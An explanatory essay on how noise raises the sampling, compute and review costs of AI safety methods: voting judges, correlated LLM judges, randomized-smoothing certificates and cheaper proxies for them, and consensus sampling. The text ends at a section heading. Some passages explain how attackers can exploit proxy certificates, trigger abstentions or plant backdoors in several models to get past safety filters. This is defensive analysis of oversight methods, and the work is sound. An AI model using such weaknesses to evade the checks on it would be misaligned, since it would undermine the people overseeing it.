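# How noise raises the compute and interaction costs of AI safety methods, and whether evaluations show it

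## How noise can raise the cost of a safety method while its results hold

AI safety methods are procedures for keeping an AI system's behaviour within bounds. They include filters that catch harmful outputs, certificates that guarantee a classifier's answer under small changes to its input, training schemes that reward good answers, and reviews in which people or other models judge what a model has written. Nearly all of them rely on signals that are sometimes wrong. A filter may misread a sentence, a human rater may click the wrong button, or a test program may accept faulty code. Many methods compensate by drawing more samples, asking more judges or training for longer. Their results are then as good as before, and the noise shows up only in the extra compute or interaction they use.

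### Quality, cost and who pays

Quality means how good a method's final results are, for example its accuracy, the share of harmful outputs it catches or the share of inputs it can certify. Cost means how much the method uses to reach those results, measured in samples, forward passes (runs of a model on one input), tokens (the words and word-pieces a language model reads and writes), training steps or human judgments. Noise means errors and disturbances in the inputs, labels, rewards or judgments the method relies on.

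Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a method was built or calibrated on and the cases it is used on. It often adds noise, because a method tends to err more on unfamiliar cases. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic grading in AI training, reports that the same verifier (a program or model that scores answers) rejected 68% of wrong answers written by a weak model and 17% of those written by a strong one.

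The burdens of a safety method fall on different people. The developer, who builds and trains the system, uses training steps and labelled examples, including some labels needed only to measure how good the method is. Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, calculated how many labelled cases their statistical guarantee needs to determine an error rate to within a factor of two, after a developer has picked the best of four configurations. It needs 571 cases if the true error rate is 10% and 8,917 if it is 1%. The operator, who runs the finished system, uses forward passes and tokens on every case for as long as the service lasts. Users bear the waiting time, the price and the abstentions, which are cases where the method refuses to give a result. The hours that human reviewers spend depend on the escalation rate, the share of cases that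 a low-compute check passes on to them or to a slower check.

These costs are hard to convert into one another, since an operator can buy another million tokens within a day but can't double a team of trained reviewers that quickly.

A budget is the most compute or interaction allowed for one case or one training run. A cost curve plots the compute or interaction needed to reach a fixed quality against the noise level. To draw one, an experimenter has to fix the quality and measure how much compute or interaction each noise level requires. Ordinary benchmarks instead measure quality while the amount used is fixed or unrecorded.

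### One judge, asked many times

In the simplest case, a person or language model acts as a judge and answers a question with two possible answers, such as whether a text contains instructions for making a weapon. The judge is right with probability ½ + γ, where γ is the judge's margin over chance. A judge who is right 60% of the time has a margin of 0.1. Someone asks the judge the same question *n* times, gets independent answers, and goes with the majority.

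Count each right answer as 1 and each wrong answer as 0. The average of the *n* answers should then land near ½ + γ. The majority can be wrong only if the average falls to ½ or lower, which means that it has missed its expected value by at least γ. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent quantities strays from its expectation, limits the probability of such a miss to e^(−2nγ²). Setting this equal to δ, the error one is willing to accept, and solving for *n* gives

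n = ln(1/δ) / (2γ²).

For an error of 1%, ln(1/δ) is about 4.605, and the number of votes follows by division. Hoeffding's inequality slightly overestimates how many votes are needed, so the table also gives the smallest sufficient number, calculated from exact binomial probabilities.

| Judge is right | Margin γ | Votes that suffice by Hoeffding | Votes by exact count | Accuracy of the majority |
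|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 0.40 | 15 | 5 | at least 99% |
| 60% of the time | 0.10 | 231 | about 130 | at least 99% |
| 55% of the time | 0.05 | 922 | about 540 | at least 99% |

The weakest judge needs about 60 times the resources of the best one by Hoeffding's figures, and about 100 times by the exact ones. The last column alone gives no reason to prefer one judge to another.

Li and Long paid $14.28 for 38,871 calls to gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, on mathematics problems, with each call using about 300 tokens. If a safety judgment cost the same as one of these calls, 15 votes would cost roughly half a cent per case and 922 votes would cost 34 cents. An operator with a million cases a day would pay about $5,500 a day for 15 votes per case, or $339,000 for 922. If human judges needed two minutes per vote, 922 votes on a single case would take 31 hours.

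Under the formula, the number of votes is more sensitive to noise in the judge than to the error target. Cutting the target error tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%, raises the number of votes by only half, while enough noise to halve the judge's margin quadruples it.

*Two Sample Sizes in Test-Time LLM Ensembling* (2026) gives a general version of this bound that covers questions with more than two answers. If there are *A* possible answers and the right one is more probable than its strongest rival by at least *r*, the result of *T* votes is wrong with probability at most (A−1)e^(−Tr²/2). For a yes-or-no question, the gap is 2γ and the bound reduces to Hoeffding's e^(−2Tγ²).

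A better rule for when to stop sampling can save many samples on easy cases, but on hard ones it cannot avoid the inverse-square growth that noise causes. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) shows this for the problem of certifying which answer a language model gives most often. Its procedure needs a number of samples that grows with the inverse square of the gap between the leading answer and the runner-up. The paper also proves that, unless the leading answer is itself rare, no procedure with the same error guarantee can improve on this in the worst case by more than constants and logarithmic terms.

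### Judges that are worse than chance on some cases

Majority voting helps only when the margin is positive, meaning that the judge is right more than half the time. At a margin of zero, the majority of 1,001 votes is no better than a coin toss. Below zero, more votes make the verdict worse. If a judge who is right 40% of the time is asked 231 times, the majority verdict is wrong at least 99% of the time.

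A judge can beat chance on average and still fall below it on particular cases. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time on six cases in ten and 15% of the time on the other four. Its average is 60%, the same as the judge in the middle row of the table. Repetition makes it almost always right on the first group and almost always wrong on the second, so its accuracy stays near 60% however many votes the operator collects. The calculation that gave 99% for 231 votes used the average margin, but the effect of repetition depends on the margin on each case.

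Li and Long show how common this is on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems with no safety content. They prove that voting amplifies whichever answer the model favours: if the right answer leads, the error shrinks exponentially with the number of votes, and if a wrong answer leads, the chance of recovering the right one shrinks exponentially too. Then they took nine samples per problem. A wrong answer outvoted the right one on 28.4% of the problems for gpt-4.1-mini and on 27.2% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Nine samples are few, and a narrow defeat may be bad luck that further samples would reverse. Most of the defeats were not narrow, though. For gpt-4.1-mini the right answer turned up at least once, and lost, on 6.6% of the problems, which leaves almost 22% on which it never appeared at all. (Each solution had a limit of 1,024 tokens, so some of these failures may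 come from the limit and not from the model's leanings.)

Agreement among the votes doesn't identify the cases with a negative margin, because nine identical answers show only that the model's answer is stable, and it can still be wrong. Finding these cases requires examples with trusted labels, and so human judgment rather than just more forward passes. The same break at zero appears in training, where the margin's place is taken by a verifier's J, the rate at which it accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones.

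### Judges that err together

Hoeffding's inequality also assumes that the votes err independently. If they don't, extra votes repeat information that earlier votes already supplied.

The loss has a simple formula. The average of *n* independent votes, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/n. If every pair of votes has the same correlation *r*, the variance becomes (σ²/n)(1 + (n−1)r). Comparing the two shows that *n* correlated votes steady the average only as much as

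n / (1 + (n−1)r)

independent ones. This is the number of effective votes. As *n* grows it approaches 1/r and never exceeds it. At a correlation of 0.1, which sounds harmless, a thousand judges are worth 9.9 votes and a million are worth just under 10.

The uneven judge with 90% and 15% accuracy is an example of this too. Across all its cases, the correlation between two of its votes is 0.56, because learning that one vote was wrong makes it likely that the case is a bad one. So any number of its votes is worth at most about 1.8 independent ones. Asking several different models instead of one model several times would fix this if the models had different weaknesses.

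Models used as judges generally don't err independently. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, which Gupta and Joshi cite, found that nine leading models carry about two effective votes, as defined by the formula above, which goes back to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Kohli gave nine judges from seven model families 1,000 items of natural language inference, a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their majority label counted as correct. The correlation between two judges' errors, averaged over all 36 pairs, was 0.391. At that correlation, nine judges are worth 2.18 votes, and no number of similar judges would be worth more than about 2.6. The first five judges alone are worth 1.96.

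The panel was barely more accurate than its best member, scoring 72.0% against 71.8%, while a simulation of nine independent judges with the same individual error rates reached about 94%. On two related sets of items, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

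Ambiguous items explain some of the correlation between the judges, but far from all of it. Kohli deliberately included many items on which the human labellers disagreed, so some of the judges' "errors" may be defensible readings. But on items where at least 80% of the labellers agreed, the nine judges still counted for only 2.67 effective votes. On RewardBench, a test in which judges pick the better of two responses, they counted for 1.99.

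None of these tasks was about safety. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applied the same formula to newer models and included PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of response pairs that people compared with safety in mind. On 300 of those pairs, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, had a mean error correlation of 0.60, which made them worth 1.37 independent votes. Their majority vote was right 68.0% of the time, compared with 71% for the average judge among them, so an operator would have paid for three judges and got slightly lower accuracy than the average judge gave alone.

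Hossain and colleagues warn against using effective votes to predict accuracy, and their results show why. On RewardBench, a mixed panel of eleven strong and weak judges had 3.83 effective votes and scored 91.5%. The three strong judges scored 93.3%, even though they tended to make the same errors and so had only 1.41 effective votes.

The effect of correlation on the final error also depends on how the correlation is spread across cases. Suppose each judge is right 60% of the time, and that all judges give the same shared answer on 39% of cases and vote independently on the rest. The correlation between any two judges is then 0.39, about what Kohli measured. However large the panel, it still errs on 40% of the shared cases, so even if it gets nearly all the independent cases right, its error never drops below about 16%. Other arrangements with the same correlation would have different minimum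 errors. The formula for effective votes shows that extra judges soon stop adding information, but it doesn't give the accuracy at which the panel stops improving.

A judge model can also make the same mistakes as the model it judges. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), the judge marks these shared mistakes as correct, which inflates the scores of models weaker than itself. Running the same judge again would inflate those scores again.

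### When the examples stay few and the computation explodes

In the voting example, each vote is both a sample and a unit of work, so the number of samples and the amount of computation rise together. In other problems, one can grow faster than the other. The standard example is learning parity with noise, a problem from learning theory.

A learner has to recover a secret string of *n* bits from examples. Each example consists of a random string of *n* bits and a label, which records whether the number of positions where both that string and the secret have a 1 is odd or even. Without noise, each example gives a linear equation in the *n* unknown bits, and slightly more than *n* examples are enough to determine the secret. Gaussian elimination, which adds equations together to eliminate the unknowns one by one, solves the system in about n³ steps. For 100 bits that is about a million steps,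 which a laptop finishes almost instantly.

Now suppose each label is flipped with some fixed probability, say one in four. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman point out in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* that a number of examples proportional to *n* is still enough to identify the secret, because it will almost certainly fit the labels better than any other string. But finding it is hard. Trying every candidate would mean testing 2^n strings, which is about 10^30 for a 100-bit secret.

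Gaussian elimination no longer works because it adds equations, which compounds their errors instead of cancelling them as a majority vote does. If each label is wrong with probability η, the sum of *s* labels is right with probability ½ + ½(1−2η)^s. At η = ¼, a single label has a margin of 0.25 over chance, and the sum of ten has a margin of about 0.0005. By the formula for majority votes, it would take nearly ten million such sums to settle one bit with 99% confidence. Elimination on 100 unknowns may add dozens of equations at a time. If it adds fifty, the number of sums needed passes 10^31, which is worse than trying every secret.

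The algorithm of Blum and colleagues limits how many examples it adds together. It cuts the strings into blocks, sorts the examples by their contents in one block, and adds together examples that match there, which turns that block into zeros. It then repeats this for the next block. With about ½ log₂ n blocks, each surviving equation is a sum of only about √n original examples, and a majority vote over many such equations recovers the secret bit by bit. The method needs a huge number of examples to find matches in every block. Lyubashevsky showed in 2005 how to use few real examples by combining them into synthetic ones, but this takes more computation.

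| Problem and method | Examples | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| No noise, Gaussian elimination | about n | about n³ |
| Noise, trying every secret | proportional to n | about 2^n |
| Noise, Lyubashevsky | n^(1+ε), for any small constant ε | 2^O(n/log log n) |
| Noise, Blum and colleagues | 2^O(n/log n) | 2^O(n/log n) |

Noise leaves the required number of examples almost unchanged, but a learner that uses only that many needs close to the full exponential number of steps. The fastest known method needs large numbers of both examples and steps. *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (Kothari, Lin and Manohar, September 2026) states that these two algorithms were still the best after more than twenty years.

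Nobody has proved that a fast algorithm is impossible. *Near-Optimal Time-Sparsity Trade-Offs for Solving Noisy Linear Equations* (2024) cites an exponential lower bound for learners that can use only statistical averages over the examples, but the algorithm of Blum and colleagues is not limited in this way. Researchers believe the problem is hard mainly because long efforts to find a fast algorithm have failed, and cryptographers have built encryption schemes on that belief. *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy $k$-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026) reports that, for a secret of n bits, the problem is widely conjectured to stay hard even when only about one label in √n is wrong, which is 1% of the labels when n is 10,000.

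Beliefs of this sort can change quickly. Privacy International's *Mathematics, cryptography and AI* reported on 1 December 2026 that Anthropic had announced a new way to solve a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) on which two newer encryption schemes depend. The announcement concerns lattices, not parities. Brumfiel (2026) reported in *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* that experts see no immediate risk in the method and doubt that it will ever be usable.

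No safety method learns parities, but the example shows why it matters what a developer counts. A developer who recorded only the number of labelled examples would see that number barely rise with noise, even though noise had made the task infeasible.

### Three patterns

Cases like these fall into three patterns, and the judges from the voting example can stand for all of them.

In the mildest pattern, noise makes a method need more compute or interaction but doesn't make its results worse. The judge who is right 55% of the time still reaches 99% accuracy, like the others, but needs 922 votes instead of 15. Whoever pays for the votes will notice the increase, but it doesn't show in the verdicts alone.

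When the number of votes is fixed, noise lowers accuracy instead of requiring more votes. If each of the three judges gets only 15 votes per case, with the same noise and method as before, the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time for the best judge, 79% for the middle one and 65% for the weakest.

If votes are no more accurate than chance, or if they share their errors, the accuracy of the result can't rise above a certain limit however many votes are added, and adding more may lower it.

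Gupta and Joshi find much the same division in training with imperfect verifiers. Random errors mostly slow learning, and under a fixed budget they also lower the final accuracy. If the verifier accepts wrong answers that the model can learn to produce, training can stall or ruin the model, sometimes even when such errors are rare at the start. The evidence is narrow for so many studies, since 44 of the 46 that train a model use one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks are mathematical.

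A low score caused by too few votes can look like a limit on the method's accuracy. If a judge has a 55% chance of being right on each vote, independently, the majority of 15 votes is right 65% of the time, and enough additional votes would raise that to 99%. A judge who is always right on 65% of cases and always wrong on the rest also scores 65% with 15 votes, but more votes would not raise the score. Testing both judges again with a few hundred votes would show the difference.

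## Robustness certificates that rest on repeated sampling

A robustness certificate guarantees that no small change to an input can change a classifier's answer. Without one, an attacker can often make a classifier mislabel a photograph by altering its pixels too slightly for a person to notice, and many defences against this have failed once someone designed a stronger attack. A certificate covers every change up to a stated size, including changes no attacker has tried yet. Randomized smoothing, the main way to certify large models, gets its guarantee from a majority vote over one model's answers to thousands of noisy copies of the same input. Researchers have tested it mostly on classifying photographs by the object they show, which is not a safety task, but the compute it needs is unusually easy to track because each answer takes one forward pass.

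### From noisy copies to a radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the method its standard form. The procedure, as *Robust and Accurate* (2022) sets it out, has four steps:

1. Make a small batch of copies of the image, add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, run the classifier on each copy and pick the most frequent class.
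2. Make a much larger batch of *n* fresh noisy copies and count how often the classifier picks that class. The old copies can't serve again, because they favour the class that won on them.
3. From the count, calculate a Clopper-Pearson lower bound *p* on the probability that the classifier picks this class on a noisy copy. The bound is too high with a chance of at most α, which researchers usually set to 0.001.
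4. If *p* is above ½, certify the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 99% becomes 2.33. With σ = 0.5 and a lower bound of 90%, the radius is 0.64. The radius limits the total change to the image, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. According to Cohen and colleagues, a change of size 1.0 could move one pixel by 255 brightness levels, the whole range, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

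Moving the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. If the move is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the classifier's class probabilities can't change much. In the worst case, the border between two classes is a flat plane perpendicular to the move. The winning class's probability then falls from *p* to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ) after a move of size *d*, and it stays above ½ until *d* reaches σΦ⁻¹(p), which is the certified radius. Cohen and colleagues also proved that these probabilities alone can't certify a larger radius.

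The method adds Gaussian noise, and the developer chooses its size σ. Blur, bad lighting and an attacker's changes are a second kind of noise, which comes with the data and which the defender does not choose. A larger σ gives larger certified radii but hides more of the picture's detail. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the smoothed classifier of Cohen and colleagues was right on 67% of images at σ = 0.25 and on 44% at σ = 1. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) reports that abstentions, where the classifier declines to answer, possibly account for more of such a drop than wrong answers do.

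The classifier also has to handle the added noise, and if it can't, more sampling doesn't help. In *Denoised smoothing*, Salman's team applied the method to off-the-shelf ImageNet classifiers that had not been trained on noisy images. They could certify the right answer on 4% of images at a radius of 0.5. Adding a separate model to clean up each noisy copy before classification raised this to 31%, or 33% when the team could fit the cleaning model to the classifier.

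### Two ways the sample count grows

One way is through the radius. Suppose all *n* copies get the same answer, which is the best possible result. If the true probability of that answer were *p*, a unanimous vote would happen with chance pⁿ, so the lower bound is the value at which pⁿ equals α, namely α^(1/n). The certified radius can therefore never exceed σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). At α = 0.001, this ceiling is 2.46σ for 1,000 copies and 3.81σ for 100,000, so a hundred times the cost makes the largest possible radius about 55% longer. Solving for *n* gives the least number of copies for a given radius:

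| Radius to certify | Unanimous copies needed at α = 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 1σ | 40 |
| 2σ | 301 |
| 3σ | 5,114 |
| 4σ | about 218,000 |

With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 noisy copies, no image can get a radius above 0.95, however easy it is to classify. To certify a radius of 1.0, a developer must either use more than twice as many copies or raise σ. Cohen and colleagues got their best result at that radius with σ = 0.5, where ordinary accuracy was 57% instead of 67%. A developer can therefore get a larger radius by running more forward passes or by accepting lower accuracy, but a table of certified accuracies shows only the accuracy, not the number of forward passes.

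Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, found that the usual lower bound is too cautious near this ceiling. He makes the bound exact by adding a random draw to its calculation. When all 1,000 copies agree, a typical draw raises the radius from 2.46σ to about 2.50σ without extra passes.

The number of copies needed also grows for images near the border between two classes, where the winning class has a probability close to ½. It grows at the same rate as the number of votes needed from a judge with a small margin. At α = 0.001, an image whose winning class has a probability of 60% needs about 250 copies for an even chance of getting any certificate. At 51% it needs about 24,000, and at 50.1% about 2.4 million. With a fixed number of copies, the method abstains on such images.

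Perturbations to the input can move images toward the decision boundary, so certifying them takes more noisy copies. For example, if an image's class has a probability of 90% under noise of σ = 0.5 and an attacker pushes the image in the worst direction, the worst-case formula gives the new probability. That probability determines how many copies are needed for a 50% chance of a certificate.

| Size of the attacker's change | Probability of the right class | Copies needed |
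|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 14 |
| 0.25 | 78% | about 30 |
| 0.50 | 61% | about 200 |
| 0.60 | 53% | about 2,300 |
| 0.64 | 50.06% | about 6 million |

The right class is still ahead in every row. An evaluation that counted only changed answers would therefore show no damage, even though the compute needed to certify the answer has risen more than a hundredfold by the fourth row. The attacker could also use this to make the system refuse images it would have classified correctly.

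Some abstentions come from a shortcut in the bound rather than a hard image. The procedure lumps all the losing classes together, so it can never certify a winner with less than half the probability. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, point out that comparing the winner with its strongest rival can work in such cases. If the winner has 45% and the runner-up 5%, the comparison allows a radius of 0.76σ, while the shortcut abstains after any number of samples. The comparison needs bounds that are valid for all classes at once. With 1,000 classes, that means dividing α by 1,000, which roughly doubles the samples needed for the same precision. Delattre and colleagues therefore put the unlikely classes into a few groups, so that α is divided only by the number of groups.

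### Proxy certificates on ImageNet

One certificate commonly takes 100,000 forward passes. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, put the time needed to certify 50,000 ImageNet images this way at over 1,500 hours on a single graphics processor of the kind Cohen and colleagues used. Some set-ups use only 2,000 passes, but even that is a lot for a service that has to answer in real time.

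*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces most of the sampling with a proxy, which runs the classifier once on a noisy copy of the image and approves the image if the classifier is confident enough. The developer sets the required confidence beforehand by running the full certificate on a few hundred unlabelled images and finding the lowest threshold at which the proxy only rarely approves images that the full certificate refused.

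An operator can use the proxy alone or run the full certificate on every image the proxy rejects. On 2,048 ImageNet images, with σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.14, the three options compared as follows:

| Method | Forward passes per image | Images certified | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard smoothing | 2,000 | 70.06% | each image |
| Proxy alone | 51 | 56.11% | the average over images |
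| Proxy with fallback | 829 | 72.35% | the average over images |

In each case, 50 of the passes serve only to choose the image's label by majority vote. The radius is small, about enough to change one pixel by 36 brightness levels out of 255. Standard smoothing both certified and correctly labelled 56.08% of images, compared with 48.53% for the proxy alone.

The fallback certifies a larger share of images than the full certificate on which it relies, by 2.29 percentage points. This gap is exactly the proxy's rate of false approvals, which are images that the proxy passed but the full certificate would have refused. So the extra certificates don't mean that the fallback is more robust, and a reader who saw only the share of images certified would rank the methods in the wrong order.

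The proxy gives a weaker kind of guarantee than standard smoothing, which limits the chance of error on each image separately. With the proxy, on average at most 5% of future images will be ones that it approves even though an attack has changed the answer. This limit does not apply to any particular image or class. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, about 12% of the approved cats and deer were false approvals, compared with 4% of the approved ships. The 5% limit is also an average over possible calibration sets, so the rate can be higher with an unlucky set. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest the method for work that can tolerate a known error rate, such as checking large datasets. A filter against misuse is a harder case, because people trying to get past it can send mostly the kinds of input on which the proxy errs.

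### What rejections and distribution shift do to the saving

With the fallback, the cost depends on the share of images the proxy rejects. Every image costs 51 passes, and a rejected one costs 1,950 more, so the average is

51 + 1,950 × (share rejected).

Each additional percentage point of rejections adds 19.5 passes per image. Certifying a larger radius makes the proxy stricter, and Zargarbashi and colleagues measured how quickly the saving shrinks on ImageNet:

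| Radius | Rejected by the proxy | Passes per image | Saving over 2,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.2% | 523 | 3.82 times |
| 0.14 | 39.9% | 829 | 2.41 times |
| 0.25 | 50.9% | 1,042 | 1.92 times |
| 0.50 | 75.0% | 1,512 | 1.32 times |

The figures for a radius of 0.14 are slightly inconsistent. A proxy that approves 56.11% of images rejects 43.89%, not 39.9%, so the fallback would take about 907 passes. The saving would then be a factor of 2.2 instead of 2.4, which changes little.

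Calibration also requires more images as the radius grows. To allow for attacks, the developer has to keep the rate of false approvals on clean images well below 5%, at 1.6% for a radius of 0.25 and 0.41% for a radius of 0.5. Confirming these rates takes at least 62 and 244 calibration images, respectively. By the same formula, a radius of 0.75 would require about 1,200. These experiments used 200 to 500, and the basic proxy approves nothing at that radius. A variant that draws 20,000 noisy copies per calibration image, used with a larger model, still certified 38.9% of ImageNet images at 0.75. This variant moves the computation from every future image to a single preparation stage.

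All of this assumes that later clean images resemble the calibration images. An attacker may alter each image within the radius, but the mix of images must stay the same. If the mix shifts and the classifier becomes less confident, the proxy rejects more images and the number of passes climbs toward 2,001, but the results stay sound. If the classifier instead remains confident on new images where its answers are fragile, the proxy approves images it should reject, and they never reach the fallback. The number of passes then falls even though the guarantee no longer holds, so an operator who monitored only compute would mistake the failure for an improvement.

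Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend recalibrating on recent images after a shift, which requires computing the full certificate for those images but doesn't require labels. Recalibrating on 500 images takes about a million forward passes. This adds about one pass per image if it is spread over a million images, but a service that receives few images a day and whose inputs change daily could lose most of the computation it had saved.

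Published measurements on disturbed images are more informative about quality than about compute. Zargarbashi and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 images with a method designed to break smoothing. At a radius of 0.12, the proxy approved 44.9% of the attacked images, against 47.3% of clean ones in a separate run, and at 0.5 it approved 10.5% against 17.0%. False approvals stayed below 5% throughout. The compute formula implies that a fallback at the larger radius would need about 1,800 passes per attacked image and 1,670 per clean one. This increase is small relative to the number of passes clean images already need, and it is uncertain because the result for attacked images comes from two calibration runs that differed by several points.

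*Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) used examples of blur, compression and other everyday image damage to build certificates of robustness to such damage on CIFAR-10. The strongest smoothing noise gave the most certified robustness but reduced ordinary accuracy somewhat. The results are reported as the share of images certified at each radius, so they don't show how many more samples a damaged image needs than a clean one to reach the same radius.

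Abstentions can distort such comparisons in either direction. *Robust Privacy* (2026), which uses smoothing to keep a model from leaking personal data, notes that smoothed classifiers abstain more often on difficult tasks. It counts every abstention when measuring guarantees, because leaving them out would overstate the result. When testing attacks, it makes the classifier always answer, so that an attack can't fail only because the classifier abstained.

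### Other ways to save samples, and what each gives up

Early stopping keeps the guarantee for each image. A fixed plan of 100,000 copies wastes nearly all of them on an image that ten would have settled. If 100,000 are too few, the operator can't simply draw more, because the test has already used its whole error allowance α. Voráček solves both problems by splitting α over a series of checks, for instance after 2, 4, 8 and 16 copies, so that the operator may stop at any of them. In exchange, the operator loses the exact radius, because the test determines only whether the image is robust at a radius fixed in advance. Images near the threshold still need many copies because their votes are close, and no stopping rule avoids this. Voráček proves that his procedure uses as few copies as any procedure can, up to a constant factor.

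Input-specific budgets take a similar approach. In the version Park and colleagues describe, a short pilot run estimates how difficult an image is, and easy images then get fewer copies than ambiguous ones. The certificate is still computed from actual counts and remains valid for each image. A misleading pilot run reduces the certified radius or wastes passes.

Park and colleagues go further and train a second model, a surrogate, to predict from the clean image how the vote over noisy copies would turn out. A calibration step finds how much the surrogate tends to overestimate the winner's probability and subtracts that amount before calculating the radius. One forward pass then replaces up to 10,000, and the share of images certified with the right label stays within 0.84 percentage points of full sampling. The training data still have to come from full sampling, so the method reduces total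 compute only if the surrogate handles more than about 100,000 images before the inputs drift enough to require a new one. Like the proxy, it doesn't give a separate guarantee for each image and needs calibration images from the same distribution as later ones.

Laplace-bridged smoothing samples from an approximation of the classifier's behaviour under noise instead of from the classifier itself. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) run the classifier once, treat most of the network as a straight-line function near the image, and derive an approximate distribution of its answers under noise. Sampling from that distribution takes almost no computation, and the method was up to 494 times as fast as standard smoothing on small devices such as the Raspberry Pi 4. But the Clopper-Pearson bound now covers only the error from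 sampling the approximation. Whether the certificate holds for the real classifier depends on how accurate the approximation is, and Lin and colleagues offer a theoretical justification for it. The straight-line assumption is less natural at the higher noise levels needed to certify large radii.

Part of their speed-up comes from the hardware. The noisy copies don't depend on one another, so a data centre can process thousands of them in parallel. The user then waits hardly longer than for one copy, although 10,000 passes can still mean a large electricity bill. A small device has to process the copies one at a time, and that many passes can take too long for the method to be usable.

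Smoothing can also protect text classifiers. Gaussian noise can't sensibly be added to words, so *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes words or word-pieces at random and certifies that a limited number of edits can't change the classifier's answer. It adapts the share of deletions to the length of the text, which enlarges the guarantee without reducing the number of samples. Zargarbashi and colleagues tried their proxy on a classifier of this type that sorts news articles by topic. The full certificate covered 89.3% of articles against one inserted token and 14.6% against five, compared with 70.7% and 4.5% for the proxy. An attacker trying to get a harmful request past a filter can insert far more than five tokens.

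### Whether a certificate amounts to security

These savings matter only if the certificate is useful. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure and may amount to "security theater". Their main point is that the certified radius is the distance from the image the model receives to the nearest image with a different answer, and the received image may already have been attacked. A wrong answer can therefore have a large certified radius. They give the example of a classifier that returns the same class for every input with a probability of 75%, so that every input gets a useless certificate.

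They add that an attacker need not keep changes small by the certificate's measure of distance. Slightly rotating a picture changes many pixels by a lot and takes it far outside the certified radius, though a person still sees the same object. Certificates can also help attackers who see them rule out places to search for a weak spot. An organisation that believes it has a guarantee may neglect its other defences.

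The way Zargarbashi and colleagues define the problem resolves part of this. If an attacker can change an image by at most *r*, the original lies within *r* of the image received. A certificate of radius *r* around the received image therefore covers the original, and both must get the same answer. Cullen and colleagues accept this for attackers known to stay within the limit, but reply that the shared answer may still be wrong. So the disagreement is about whether anyone can know such a limit in practice. That may be possible for a camera whose sensor noise an engineer has measured, but it is hardly possible for a person typing into a chatbot.

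Cullen and colleagues also accept the objection that partial protection is better than none, but they expect the word "guarantee" to mislead users into trusting that protection too far. They consider the objection that researchers write for specialists, who know the limits, and answer that people without that knowledge will end up relying on the results. Neither answer shows that certificates do harm on balance, and the paper has no data on how users behave.

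Cullen and colleagues complain that papers on certification rarely compare methods on the resources they need, though the papers typically mention their hardware and sometimes the total running time. They want comparisons to cover memory, computing time and the scope for parallel work, because methods differ in all three. Randomized smoothing needs many passes through the model but only enough memory to hold it, while methods that track every possible change through the network's layers may need one pass and a great deal of memory. A yearly competition for methods of that second type already measures success rates and running times on shared machines, but it does not include randomized smoothing.

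## Sampling until several models or checkers agree

Some harms can't be detected by inspecting a model's answer. For example, a model can hide a credit card number in an ordinary-looking picture, sometimes in a way that is provably undetectable from the picture alone. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) therefore compare models instead of inspecting answers. Their method releases an answer only if several models could plausibly have produced it, and otherwise draws another. When the models disagree, the method needs more draws and eventually abstains.

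### How consensus sampling works

The operator has *k* models and assumes that at least *s* of them are safe, without knowing which. Each request then goes through these steps:

1. Pick one of the *k* models at random and draw an answer from it.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the *k* models gives to exactly that answer.
3. Take the average of the *s* smallest probabilities, divide it by the average of all *k*, and accept the answer with that probability.
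4. After a rejection, start again. After *R* rejections, abstain.

Suppose we sample from three models and *s* is 2. If all three give an answer the same probability, the ratio is 1 and the answer always passes. If one model gives its own doctored picture a probability of 90% and the others give it 0.01% each, the picture passes about once in 3,000 tries.

The chance of an unsafe output is at most *R* times the average risk of the *s* safest models. If *R* = 10 and each of those models produces an unsafe output once in a million requests, the chance is at most one in 100,000, however unsafe the other models are. The guarantee covers any set of unsafe outputs, including harms nobody has defined, but it is only useful if *s* models are safe on the given request. An attacker would have to plant a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour) in more than *k* − *s* models to get around this.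 Jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) are harder to stop because the same one often works on many models. The guarantee also applies to one request at a time, so risk accumulates over repeated requests.

### Rounds and abstentions

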